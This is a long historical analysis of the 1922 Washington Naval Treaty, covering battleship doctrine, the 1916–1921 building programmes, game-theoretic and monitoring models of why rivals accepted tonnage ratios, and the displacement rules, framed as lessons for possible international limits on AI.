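# The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: Limiting a Decisive Weapon Without Mutual Deterrence, and What It Implies for Ratio-Based Limits on AI

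## Battleships, the building race of 1919–1921 and the treaty in outline

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of the battle fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The three largest navies scrapped dozens of ships, and all five governments accepted a fixed ratio for the total tonnage of large warships each could own: 5 each for the United States and the British Empire, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. Such a limit is position-preserving, meaning it keeps rivals at roughly their existing relative strength without making them equal or disarming them.

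Most of the best-known arms limits date from the Cold War and rested on mutual deterrence, in which each side refrains from attack because the other could still inflict unacceptable destruction in return. Under mutual deterrence, a government can tolerate some inferiority, and even some cheating, because the weapons that survive a first strike are enough to punish the attacker. Naval powers had no such protection in 1922. A fleet could sink another fleet and then blockade a coast, but a country that had lost its fleet had little left to hurt the winner with. Most admirals also thought that battleships would decide a war at sea. When a weapon is decisive and the loser cannot retaliate, every ship by which a rival pulls ahead matters, and it is dangerous to believe a rival's promise to stop building. The treaty is unusual because five governments signed it despite this danger. A limit on AI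 would face the same difficulty if governments came to regard a lead in AI as decisive and had no comparable threat to make in return.

### The capital ship

The term "capital ship" covered battleships and battlecruisers. Battleships combined the heaviest guns afloat with armour thick enough to resist guns of the same size, while battlecruisers carried similar guns but gave up armour for speed. The negotiators also needed a legal test for ships not yet built. The UK Treaty Series' *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan kept were far above that threshold, ranging from 20,000 tons to the 41,200 tons of the British battlecruiser *Hood*.

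Officers expected these ships to settle a war in one encounter. They reasoned that only a capital ship could stand up to another capital ship, so cruisers and destroyers could scout, escort and harass but could not hold a stretch of sea against a battle fleet. Whichever side destroyed the enemy's battle fleet could therefore move its own troops and trade by sea and stop the enemy's. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, had taught this doctrine in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), which officers read in every large navy, and events seemed to confirm it. In May 1905 the Japanese fleet destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima, between Japan and Korea, and Russia made peace within months.

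During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described such a battle with a pair of equations. If all ships are of equal quality and each can fire at any enemy ship, each fleet loses ships at a rate proportional to the number of enemy ships still firing. With A and B for the numbers of ships in the two fleets, dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. The treaty would have left the United States with fifteen capital ships and Japan with nine by 1942. If fleets of those sizes fought under Lanchester's assumptions, the constant would be 225 − 81 = 144, so the larger fleet would still have twelve ships when the smaller had lost all of its own. The smaller fleet would have started with 60 per cent of the larger fleet's numbers but sunk only three ships. Real battles were messier than the equations, with bad light, poor signals and admirals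 who turned away, but the squared terms explain why naval staffs fought so hard over a few percentage points.

By 1921 the doctrine had critics. The war's one great clash of battle fleets, at Jutland in 1916, had been indecisive. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the age of the capital ship was over, according to the naval historian John Maurer in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report to his government as New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922) warned that the growing power of aircraft made the future of these fleets uncertain. But the sceptics did not set policy. The American naval experts advised their delegation that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of relative naval strength, and all three leading governments were spending money as though that were true.

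Battleships were expensive and slow to build. Salmond put the price of each of the newest British designs at about £10 million. The treaty's replacement tables allow three years from the laying of the keel to completion, and they give each ship a working life of about twenty years. A navy that lost its battle fleet early in a war could hardly expect to replace it before the war ended. Salmond also observed that new inventions and more powerful foreign ships began to make a battleship obsolete as soon as it was finished.

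### Three building programmes

The American programme came first. In August 1916, while the United States was still neutral, President Woodrow Wilson signed a naval act that included ten battleships and six battlecruisers. He wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". The navy postponed much of the work after the country entered the war in 1917, and Wilson refused to cut the programme when the fighting ended. Maurer attributes this refusal to Wilson's belief that if the United States stayed outside the League of Nations, it would have to arm itself for renewed rivalry among the great powers. Warren Harding, who succeeded him in 1921, also wanted to finish the ships at first.

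*Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), which prints the opening speeches of the president and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, describes how far American construction had gone by November 1921. One battleship was complete. Nine battleships and six battlecruisers were under construction, some of them more than 80 per cent finished, and the government had already spent over $330 million on these fifteen ships. Together they would have come to some 618,000 tons, or about 41,000 tons each, making the average ship about as large as the *Hood*, the largest capital ship that any of the five navies kept.

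Japan responded with the "eight-eight" plan, a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. Tomosaburō Katō, an admiral and the navy minister, won his government's approval for ships to counter the American ones. Maurer writes that Japanese naval officers regarded the sixteen ships as a deterrent. They had in mind deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by making it likely to fail, rather than mutual deterrence. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific would meet a Japanese fleet able to beat it. The plan was well short of completion in 1921. Two battleships, the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu*, were afloat, although the Americans counted the *Mutsu* as unfinished. Four more ships were under construction, Japan had assembled material for another two, and eight existed only as names or numbers. Salmond's figure of fourteen Japanese ships "building, or ready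 to build" leaves out the *Nagato* and the *Mutsu*, which the treaty let Japan keep.

Britain had the largest navy in the world and the oldest designs. Its fleet dated mostly from before Jutland, and that battle had shown that capital ships needed costly new protection against shells, torpedoes and mines. The treaty's tables divide the ships each country kept into pre-Jutland and post-Jutland types, and only one of the twenty-two British ships, the *Hood*, is post-Jutland. The British government was therefore preparing to build four ships that the Americans labelled "new Hoods". Salmond, who had sat with the British Empire delegation, put them at nearly 50,000 tons each and thought they would have been the most powerful vessels in the world. The American estimate was lower, at 172,000 tons for the four, or 43,000 each.

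| | Modern ships complete, November 1921 | Under construction, or material assembled | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 (the Americans disputed one) | 6 | 8 |
| British Empire | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The table shows why the British position was weaker than a count of ships suggested. If all three countries had completed their planned ships, the United States would have had sixteen modern capital ships, Japan sixteen and Britain five. Tadashi Nakatani, in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), concludes that the Royal Navy could have hoped for third place at best in such a race. Britain could have ordered more ships, but that would have given the others grounds to do the same, and Hughes told the delegates that "one program inevitably leads to another."

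### What held the race back

Money was the more obvious constraint, and it was tightest for Japan. The Japanese naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, when it made up almost a third of the national budget. Wartime inflation accounts for some of the rise, but Maurer still considers the growth extraordinary. The Japanese economy also shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. Katō, who had championed the programme, said "I am at my wit's end" and complained that national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending.

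Britain's economy contracted by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and even conservative newspapers that normally backed the navy campaigned against the cost of new battleships. The United States could best afford to keep building, but the plan met political resistance there. Senator William Borah of Idaho proposed that the president invite Britain and Japan to a conference on cutting naval expenditure, and Congress overwhelmingly adopted his resolution. Salmond called the treaty's primary purpose financial and denied that it was an agreement to keep the peace. He allowed that it helped peace in one way. Unlimited competition, he wrote, brings a "temptation to strike before it is too late" at a rival whose power is growing, and a fixed proportion between the fleets removes that temptation.

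The other obstacle was the Anglo-Japanese alliance. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902 and had last renewed the agreement in London on 13 July 1911. A decision on its future was due just as the three building programmes gathered speed. Americans disliked the alliance because it might oblige Britain to fight on Japan's side in a war between Japan and the United States. It also made comparisons between single fleets misleading. Under the ratio the powers eventually agreed, the United States would have 5 parts to Britain's 5 and Japan's 3. That was tolerable if the three fleets were separate, but very bad if Britain and Japan fought together, because the United States would then have 5 parts against 8. An American government that expected the alliance to continue therefore had a reason to keep building whatever the others promised.

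Renewing its alliance with Japan would have led Britain to provoke the United States, while dropping it would have meant turning away a partner of twenty years, which Salmond says the British government was reluctant to do. On 13 December 1921, during the conference, Britain, Japan, the United States and France signed a wider treaty to replace the alliance. They promised to respect one another's island possessions in the Pacific and to consult if a dispute arose, but the treaty did not oblige any of them to fight for another country. Under its fourth article, the alliance ended when the four governments deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923.

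### The conference

The conference met in Washington from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Five naval powers, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, negotiated the limits on ships, and Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal joined them for talks on China and the Pacific. Hughes had combined the two subjects because he hoped that a settlement in the Far East would remove quarrels that might otherwise undo a naval agreement. The conference produced three linked treaties. The Five-Power Treaty, or Washington Naval Treaty, fixed the naval powers' shares, capped the size of individual ships and began a building holiday of about ten years in which, with named exceptions, nobody would lay down a new capital ship. It set the shares as tonnages of 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.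 This is a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, though the last two shares are customarily given as 1.75. The Four-Power Treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance. In the Nine-Power Treaty, all the governments present undertook to respect China's independence and territory and to seek no new exclusive privileges there.

### Later events

- 1927: The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to limit cruisers, the smaller warships whose numbers the treaty had left free, and parted without an agreement.
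- 1930: At London the same three powers accepted ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The parties also gave up their right to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, in an article reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.
- 1934: On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The notice period was two years, and notice from one party ended the treaty for all five.
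- 1936: Japan walked out of a second London conference in January, and the Washington limits expired on 31 December.

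## Why rivals agreed to a cap without the threat of mutual destruction

Before the delegates could negotiate tonnages, their governments had to believe that a limit was possible. Modern arms control theory allows for one, although it developed around nuclear weapons. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if it comes, or lowers the cost of preparing for it. Two governments can cooperate in this way even if they distrust each other and neither has nuclear weapons. Lowering the cost of preparation, which *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) also lists as an aim, mattered most in 1922.

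### Punishment and denial

Mutual deterrence works by punishment, the threat to hurt an attacker unbearably even if the attack succeeds. No navy could make that threat convincingly in 1922. A battleship's guns reached about twenty miles, so a fleet could wreck a port but not a country, and a blockade required command of the sea first and then took months or years to take effect. Japan's naval officers had wanted their sixteen ships for denial, which means being able to make an attack fail.

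The submarine was a partial exception. Britain depended on imported food and raw materials, and during the First World War German submarines had attacked that trade without first beating the British battle fleet. A weaker navy could therefore punish a stronger one. France wanted freedom to build submarines and cruisers partly because it hoped to gain political leverage over Britain, according to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of historians' essays. But the German campaign had failed after years of effort and had helped bring the United States into the war, so it was a poor model for a deterrent.

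Each country therefore had to deter attack by being able to defeat it, which depended on the size of its fleet relative to the attacker's. By Lanchester's equations, a fleet that fights an enemy r times its size, where r is less than 1, ends the battle with a fraction √(1 − r²) of its ships. The larger fleet would keep 80 per cent of its ships whether fifteen met nine or fifty met thirty. If two navies shrink in the same proportion, the expected result of a battle between them stays the same and both countries save money. A limit that preserves their relative strength can therefore make sense to both, even though neither can punish the other.

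The equal-proportions argument leaves out the effects of absolute fleet size. Fewer ships are harder to spread over several oceans, which mattered to Britain. A smaller fleet is also less able to fight far from home, which favoured the defender. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) cites Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, who judged that the treaty left neither the Japanese nor the American fleet able to conduct offensive operations. Distance was therefore part of the reason rivals could accept a cap, and the negotiators had to allow for it when they set the shares.

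### What the three governments wanted

According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments seek disarmament, stability or advantage from arms treaties, and the treaties that worked served several of these purposes at once. The three main governments at Washington signed the treaty for quite different reasons.

The American government gained a way out of a programme that Congress was tired of paying for. But at a White House dinner on 12 October 1921, Harding told Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, that he felt strongly about building the six battlecruisers. He also wanted an opening offer generous enough to satisfy the public. Lodge expected Britain and Japan to refuse it, and noted in his diary that the responsibility would then lie with them. Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first,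 but if they wanted a race, "the United States is going to go to it". In Goldstein and Maurer's reading, Harding stood to gain from either answer, since agreement would save money and refusal would help him persuade Congress to build the ships.

Britain had more to give up, because it had been the leading naval power for over a century. Lloyd George had said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas, according to Maurer in The National Interest. His government first tried unilateral restraint. After the war it cancelled three sister ships of the *Hood*, and Lord Grey, its ambassador in Washington in late 1919, advised modest naval estimates in the hope that the Americans would follow. The Americans went on building, and by the winter of 1920–21 the cabinet had reluctantly concluded that Britain would have to compete. Lloyd George compared this decision with the one to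 go to war in 1914.

The cost of competing alarmed Britain even before anyone ordered a ship. Admiral John Jellicoe, who toured the empire in 1919 to assess its naval needs, wanted sixteen capital ships in the Pacific alone and expected them to cost £14 million a year to operate. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, and Lloyd George feared that Washington might demand harsher repayment terms if the two countries fell out. The treaty gave Britain equality with the American fleet at a cost it could afford. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had vowed to resign before he surrendered supremacy, but ministers overruled his objections to the building holiday.

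Japan gained a ceiling on the fleet it feared most. Katō, who led the delegation in Washington while still navy minister, told colleagues that it was to Japan's advantage to keep the stronger Anglo-American powers "tied down" to a ratio, even one that left Japan inferior. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* attributes similar reasoning to him: if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink the fleet that threatened it. His professional advisers had insisted on 70 per cent of American strength. When the Americans refused, he asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo what to do. They replied that a breakdown in the talks would bring an even keener race, which Japan could not win on numbers, and they accepted less than 70 per cent. According to 1914-1918-online, Katō silenced protests from naval officers in his delegation by appealing to good relations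 with America and to the national finances.

The minister did not persuade everyone. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Katō Kanji, another admiral in the delegation and no ally of his, shouted in tears that for him war with America had begun.

### The American power to outbuild

A government judges a treaty against what it expects to happen without one. In a November 1921 telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *500.A492/176a*), Hughes reduced the choice to competing in production or stopping where the navies stood. Britain and Japan expected to do badly in the competition. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, who had little doubt that the United States would outstrip Britain. Katō said of such a contest that "we are simply not up to it." Both men were thinking more of American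 shipyards, steel and tax revenue than of the American fleet as it stood in 1921.

The United States, as the strongest builder, could obtain a limit more easily than Britain or Japan could. If Japan had offered to stop building, Washington would have gained little that it could not get by spending. When the United States made the offer, with fifteen ships under construction, Britain and Japan could accept it and avoid a future in which their relative position got worse every year. If the Americans had already finished those ships, they would have had to sink them to make the same offer, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that.

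If Congress was so unwilling to pay, the threat was partly a bluff, which complicates the argument. In his study of arms control, *Calculated Risks*, Bruce Berkowitz suggests that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics would have held down battleship building in all three countries anyway. Costlow argues more mildly that arms treaties mostly ratify decisions governments have already made. He points out that in 1919 Britain had told its armed services to plan on no great war for ten years, and that Katō himself saw no chance of ever building the eight-eight fleet.

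Some restraint was likely, as the objection says, but that does not explain why the restraint was so deep. Few people involved expected governments to abandon nearly all the new ships. The American navy's General Board wanted to finish the whole 1916 programme under any agreement, and Beatty assumed that it would. The British were preparing for at least eight new capital ships and perhaps twelve. Japanese planners had drawn up several options: the full plan, a complete stop, and reduced programmes of eight battleships with four or six battlecruisers. Lloyd George had pressed for a naval agreement at the Paris peace talks in 1919 and failed. Goldstein and Maurer conclude that a managed build-up, in which each navy got some of what it wanted, was more likely. As for the bluff, the British and Japanese could not know what Congress would do if they turned Harding down, and they would have borne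 the consequences of guessing wrong.

### Why cheating did not pay

Even a government that wanted a limit could still be tempted to break it, because each would have most liked to build while the others stopped. Game theorists treat this as a repeated game, in which the players face the same choice every year and can respond to what the others did before.

Let a year of mutual compliance be worth R to a government, and a year of racing be worth P, which is less. A year in which it cheats while the others still comply is worth T, which is more than R. The others take L years to respond, and from then on everybody races. Finally, δ is the weight that the government gives to next year compared with this year, a number between 0 and 1. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T for L years and P afterwards, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as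 good when

(T − R)(1 − δ^L) ≤ (R − P)δ^L

The left side is what the cheat gains before the others respond, and the right side is what it loses once they do. Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5, which holds as long as L is at most about 6.6 years. The numbers are invented, and no one could measure the real ones, but changing them shows what the bargain was sensitive to. If cheating is worth 9 instead of 5, the others must respond within 2.7 years. If the government cares less about the future, with δ = 0.8, they have about 3.1 years. If it minds racing less, with P = 2, the limit drops to 3.8 years, so it also needs closer watching. That last case resembles the United States, which could afford a race better than its rivals, so its reluctance to pay for one was useful to them.

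Shipbuilding kept L short because a capital ship took about three years to build and was no use to its owner until it was finished. If a rival noticed the new keel after a year and took another year to fund a reply, the cheat would have an unmatched ship for about two years. With L = 2 and the original payoffs, the gain from cheating is 0.38 and the loss is 1.62. Officials at the time doubted that anyone could hide a battleship even for a year. The British Admiralty said in 1921 that it would soon hear of one from some source or other, and the French observed at about the time of the conference that a country could hardly prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing.

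L includes the time to respond to cheating as well as the time to notice it. Beatty warned that a long holiday would run down the yards that built large warships, leaving Britain slower to respond at the end of the holiday than at the beginning. Political will can also weaken. By the 1930s, Japan's naval leaders had come to believe that the Americans would not choose to build, whatever they saw. The calculation also assumes that the others can recover once they respond, which may not be true of a race that ends in a durable monopoly, the possibility that War on the Rocks raises for AI.

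### Monitoring that reassures and exposes

If early detection makes a limit safe, governments should be able to limit almost anything by letting inspectors in, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arming is wasteful because two rivals could in principle agree to whatever outcome an arms race would have produced and save the money they would have spent on weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state that means to comply could open its territory and prove it. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors would also learn where the state is weak, and the inspectors' government may prefer to use that knowledge instead of keeping the agreement.

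Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches. In each period the watcher has a chance τ of detecting an attempt to arm. A limit without inspections is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds, and k is what the effort costs. S is the two sides' combined gain from having an agreement rather than none. G is how much better off a state would be if it were newly armed than if it were caught and punished. The left side is the reward that a cheat risks losing, weighted by the chance that the other side finds out, either by detecting the effort or by meeting the finished weapon. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. The logic is the same as in the repeated game, except that cheating has a chance of being detected each period instead of being detected after a fixed delay.

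When τ is too low, the arming state has to raise it by opening up, but not so much that the watcher learns enough to do better by attacking or racing. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. Surprisingly, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because a state caught cheating at once would be no better off than if it had armed openly without a treaty.

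Coe and Vaynman test this on the years between the world wars, when governments limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Governments could count each other's warships through spies and newspaper reports, without inspectors. But a country could hide its army's strength in a pool of trained conscripts, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspecting such forces was feasible, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany. But Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and if France found out, it might stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The Americans similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors would find in the Philippines.

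The evidence is consistent with this, though some of the British documents date from 1932 and 1933 and so show what officials thought a decade after the treaty. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that makes a treaty easier to verify can also improve espionage, so better monitoring does not necessarily make agreement easier.

### The argument over relative gains

Some political scientists doubt that shared savings are enough. They think a government also cares whether its rival gains more, since the rival may turn the difference into power. In Joseph Grieco's 1988 formula, a state's satisfaction equals its own gain minus some multiple of the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. If an agreement is worth 3 to one side and 4 to the other, and the multiple is 2, the first side values the agreement at 1 and signs. If that side is more anxious and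 the multiple is 4, the value falls to −1 and it refuses, although the agreement would leave it richer. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling a related tension between the benefits that rivals share and each one's wish for the best position.

Lamberth and Scharre conclude from the history of such agreements, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable. Battleships should therefore have been hard to limit, since admirals in 1922 valued them above all other weapons. Rivals agreed partly because the treaty let each of them keep some. A ban takes the most from whoever is ahead, whereas a cap in proportion to existing fleets leaves the gap between rivals roughly where it was, so the term in Grieco's formula for concern about a rival's relative gains stays small.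 Hughes used this argument when he told Tokyo that the United States had not selected a ratio for Japan but had taken existing strength as it stood. The Japanese disputed the measurement, but disputes about measurement are easier to settle than disputes about who deserves to be stronger.

Different expectations about what would happen without a treaty also helped. Katō compared 60 per cent with the share Japan would have after several years of unrestricted American building, and thought it a good bargain. American politicians compared it with a fleet that Congress might never fund. Both sides could believe the treaty left them better off, and a treaty in which everyone expects a relative gain is much easier to sign than Grieco's formula would suggest. Such a treaty is also fragile, because the bargain looks different to any party that changes its mind about what the others would build.

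### Two earlier attempts

Two earlier negotiations help to show which of these conditions mattered, since neither pair of rivals had any means of mutual deterrence.

Argentina and Chile had been quarrelling over their border and buying warships against each other since the late 1880s. In May 1902, with British mediation, they signed a group of agreements that *May Pacts (1902)* describes as both a way to settle the boundary and a rough parity between the fleets. *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*, a Santiago pamphlet that reprints the pacts, opens with a preliminary act in which the two governments set out to agree rules for disputes of any kind, ahead of the naval agreement. That agreement, which appears in English as the *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907), is dated 28 May 1902. For five years neither country would add to its navy without giving the other eighteen months'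 notice, which removed most of the advantage of moving first. Both had ordered their big ships from European yards, where orders were hard to hide and a half-built ship could be sold to another buyer. Britain bought two Chilean battleships and Japan bought two Argentine cruisers. The peace held, although a new race began a few years later when Brazil, which was not a party, ordered battleships.

The earlier Anglo-German naval talks failed. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin to explore slowing the naval race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British cabinet would not do so unconditionally. Kaiser Wilhelm II took Britain's interest in talking as proof that his fleet frightened it, and so as a reason to keep building. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, had always opposed negotiating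 before the fleet was complete, and he had the power to block an agreement. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* concludes that the talks never stood a chance because neither side would accept terms to its disadvantage.

| | Argentina and Chile, 1902 | Britain and Germany, 1912 | Washington, 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel behind the race | Border; both accepted a way to settle it | German demand for British neutrality; no settlement | Pacific rivalries; a new treaty replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance |
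| Relative strength | Rough parity | No agreed figure; Tirpitz aimed at two-thirds of the British fleet | 5:5:3 for the three largest navies |
| View of an open race | Both wanted to stop paying | German navy would not admit that it was losing | Britain and Japan expected to lose |
| Outcome | Limit for five years | Race continued | Limit until the end of 1936 |

German battleships in 1912 were as hard to hide as Japanese ones in 1922, so visibility does not explain why only the later talks succeeded. The Berlin talks of 1912 collapsed over terms before verification became an issue. Coe and Vaynman's condition identifies which weapons a government could safely limit, but a bargain also needs rivals who accept roughly the position they already hold. The power to outbuild a rival is not enough either, because Britain had it in 1912 and used it. The cases differed in whether the losing side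 admitted it was losing, and whether the other side could make a concession that would settle the dispute behind the race. In Japan, the navy minister himself admitted it and had enough authority to overrule his admirals, whereas in Germany the admiral in charge was the chief obstacle.

British building eventually changed some German minds. The British naval attaché in Berlin, whose reports appear in Seligmann's *Britannia Victorious?* (2024), thought that Britain's evident resolve after the German naval expansion of 1912 had discredited the advocates of a still larger fleet. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had forty-five modern capital ships in service or under construction, and Germany had twenty-six. Germany had paid the full cost of a naval race to reach 58 per cent of the British total, almost the share that Japan accepted by treaty eight years later.

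## Choosing what to count and how to limit it

Governments that wanted to stop racing had to agree on how to measure a navy's strength. In the summer of 1921 Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the American navy, asked its General Board, a panel of senior officers, to define a "naval unit" and a fair relation between the five navies. Two weeks later Hughes asked the board for a "yardstick". Braisted (1991) describes the exchange from the navy's side in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The board took capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power and proposed to allow building until the American and British battle fleets reached 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese 600,000. Hughes cut those ceilings roughly in half but kept capital ships as the measure.

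### Tons, ships, guns, money or men

Limiting the number of ships would have been easiest to check, but the seventy capital ships that the five navies kept ranged from old Italian battleships of 12,600 tons to the much larger *Hood*. If each had counted as one, every government would have had a reason to replace its smallest ship with the largest its yards could build, and the arms race would have continued through larger ships.

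A count of guns would have favoured ships with many guns and thin armour, and it would have needed an exchange rate between calibres. The Americans and the British ran into this problem in 1929, when they tried to compare large cruisers with 8-inch guns and smaller ones with 6-inch guns by a formula combining tonnage, age and calibre. Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's authority on limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, partly because the smaller gun fired faster. He estimated that a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the navy's General Board said 50. An old 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would therefore count as 10,000 × 0.96 × 0.6 = 5,760 tons on Jones's figures, but 4,800 with the board's figure for age. The navy kept its values secret from the British while bargaining over the result. The board concluded that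 tonnage by category was the most dependable measure and that such a formula was the least desirable, since the answer depended on values that somebody had to choose.

The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had both invited governments to study limits on armed forces and war budgets. Hughes reminded the delegates on the opening day that neither had produced any limits. A spending cap would have favoured countries with low wages and cheap steel, and those that already owned a large fleet, because money spent in earlier years would not have counted. A finance ministry could also have evaded it by moving a dockyard's bills to another department. A cap on sailors would have favoured countries that could call up trained men quickly, such as Britain, which had the largest merchant marine to draw on.

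Tonnage avoided most of these problems. Foreigners can estimate a ship's weight from its length, beam and draught, and the weight limits how much gun, armour and machinery the ship can carry. But tonnage is a poor guide to age and quality, since a ton built in 1912 counted the same as one built in 1921.

Hughes's advisers also thought capital-ship tonnage could represent a whole navy, not just its battle fleet, because the allowance of smaller warships should bear a reasonable relation to it. This would work only if the smaller ships were kept in proportion, so the American draft, which Harding and Hughes print in full, also capped them in the same 5:5:3 ratio.

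The negotiators also had to decide whether a government could move tonnage between types of ship. The Washington treaty set separate totals for capital ships and aircraft carriers, so Japan could not give up a battleship to get two more carriers. France later argued at Geneva for "global" limitation, under which each country would divide a single total tonnage as it liked. Separate totals made a rival's future fleet more predictable, but they suited countries with needs like those of the countries that drew up the categories.

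### Standard displacement

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard. That weight can change by thousands of tons during a voyage, and each navy had its own convention for the load at which to measure it. The treaty therefore set a single rule for all of them, which appears in the definitions at the end of the UK Treaty Series text.

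Under that rule, the ship must be "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", which prevented a government from reporting the weight of a half-fitted hull. All armament and ammunition count, so a government gained nothing by weighing a ship with empty magazines. The crew's provisions and fresh water also count, as do miscellaneous stores of every kind "intended to be carried in war". The definition excludes fuel and reserve feed water, the spare fresh water for the boilers. A ton means 2,240 pounds (1,016 kilograms), and navies that used metric tons had to convert.

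The treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage because the Americans objected to counting it. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval-history blog, explains that the obvious method was to weigh each ship with some fixed fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. American ships carried more fuel than ships designed for the Mediterranean because they had to cross the Pacific. Suppose an American battleship needed 5,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one 2,000. If fuel had counted toward the 35,000-ton limit, the American designer would have had 30,000 tons for everything else and the Italian 33,000. With fuel left out, both had 35,000.

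The rule helped the United States most and Japan and Italy least, since they expected to fight near home. Britain gained less than the United States because it could refuel at bases around the world. Naval Gazing notes that the American ship was still at a small disadvantage. The likely reason is that larger fuel tanks and the hull around them also add weight. No warship ever went to sea in the standard condition, but that did not matter as long as every navy calculated displacement the same way.

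Ships already complete kept their ratings under each country's own system, and only later ships had to use the new standard one. This saved the delegates from reweighing seventy ships during the conference. But Britain rated its ships in "legend" tons, a design figure that came out lower than the standard one. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report from December 1921, put 35,000 British legend tons at about 37,000 by American reckoning, so the difference was public before the treaty was signed. The American delegation was still shocked when the British disclosed at Geneva in 1927 that their capital ships came to some 604,000 tons. The American fleet was about 525,850 tons and the Japanese 301,320, so the ratio of British to American to Japanese tonnage was roughly 5.7 to 5 to 2.9.

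The phrase about stores "intended to be carried in war" also caused trouble, because only a ship's owner knows what it intends to carry. In Hansard (1931), the record of the British parliament, Commander Bellairs asked whether all the parties included the full war load, and the Admiralty answered that it had no reason to suppose otherwise. Bellairs also asked how many days of food and water to assume for the crew, which the definition does not specify.

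### Totals, and limits on each ship

The treaty set a tonnage ceiling for each navy that applied to replacements, so the fleets the five countries kept in 1922 did not have to meet it at once.

| | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their rated tonnage | Ceiling on replacement tonnage | Ceiling on aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
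| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Britain and France began well above their ceilings and would come down to them as old ships wore out. The carrier totals were more generous to the two smallest navies, giving them about 2.2 parts each to 5 each for the United States and Britain. There were also limits on each individual carrier, as there were on individual ships of every other type.

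| | Largest standard displacement | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ship | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships in each navy | 8 inches |
| Other warships | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

The two larger carriers had to fit within the carrier total, and a navy could convert them from capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped. The Americans converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* under this rule, and the Japanese converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. The treaty also limited the number of guns on a carrier, so that a navy could not add a flight deck to a battleship and count it as a carrier. A carrier with any gun above 6 inches could have at most ten guns above 5 inches, or eight if it was one of the larger conversions, not counting anti-aircraft guns.

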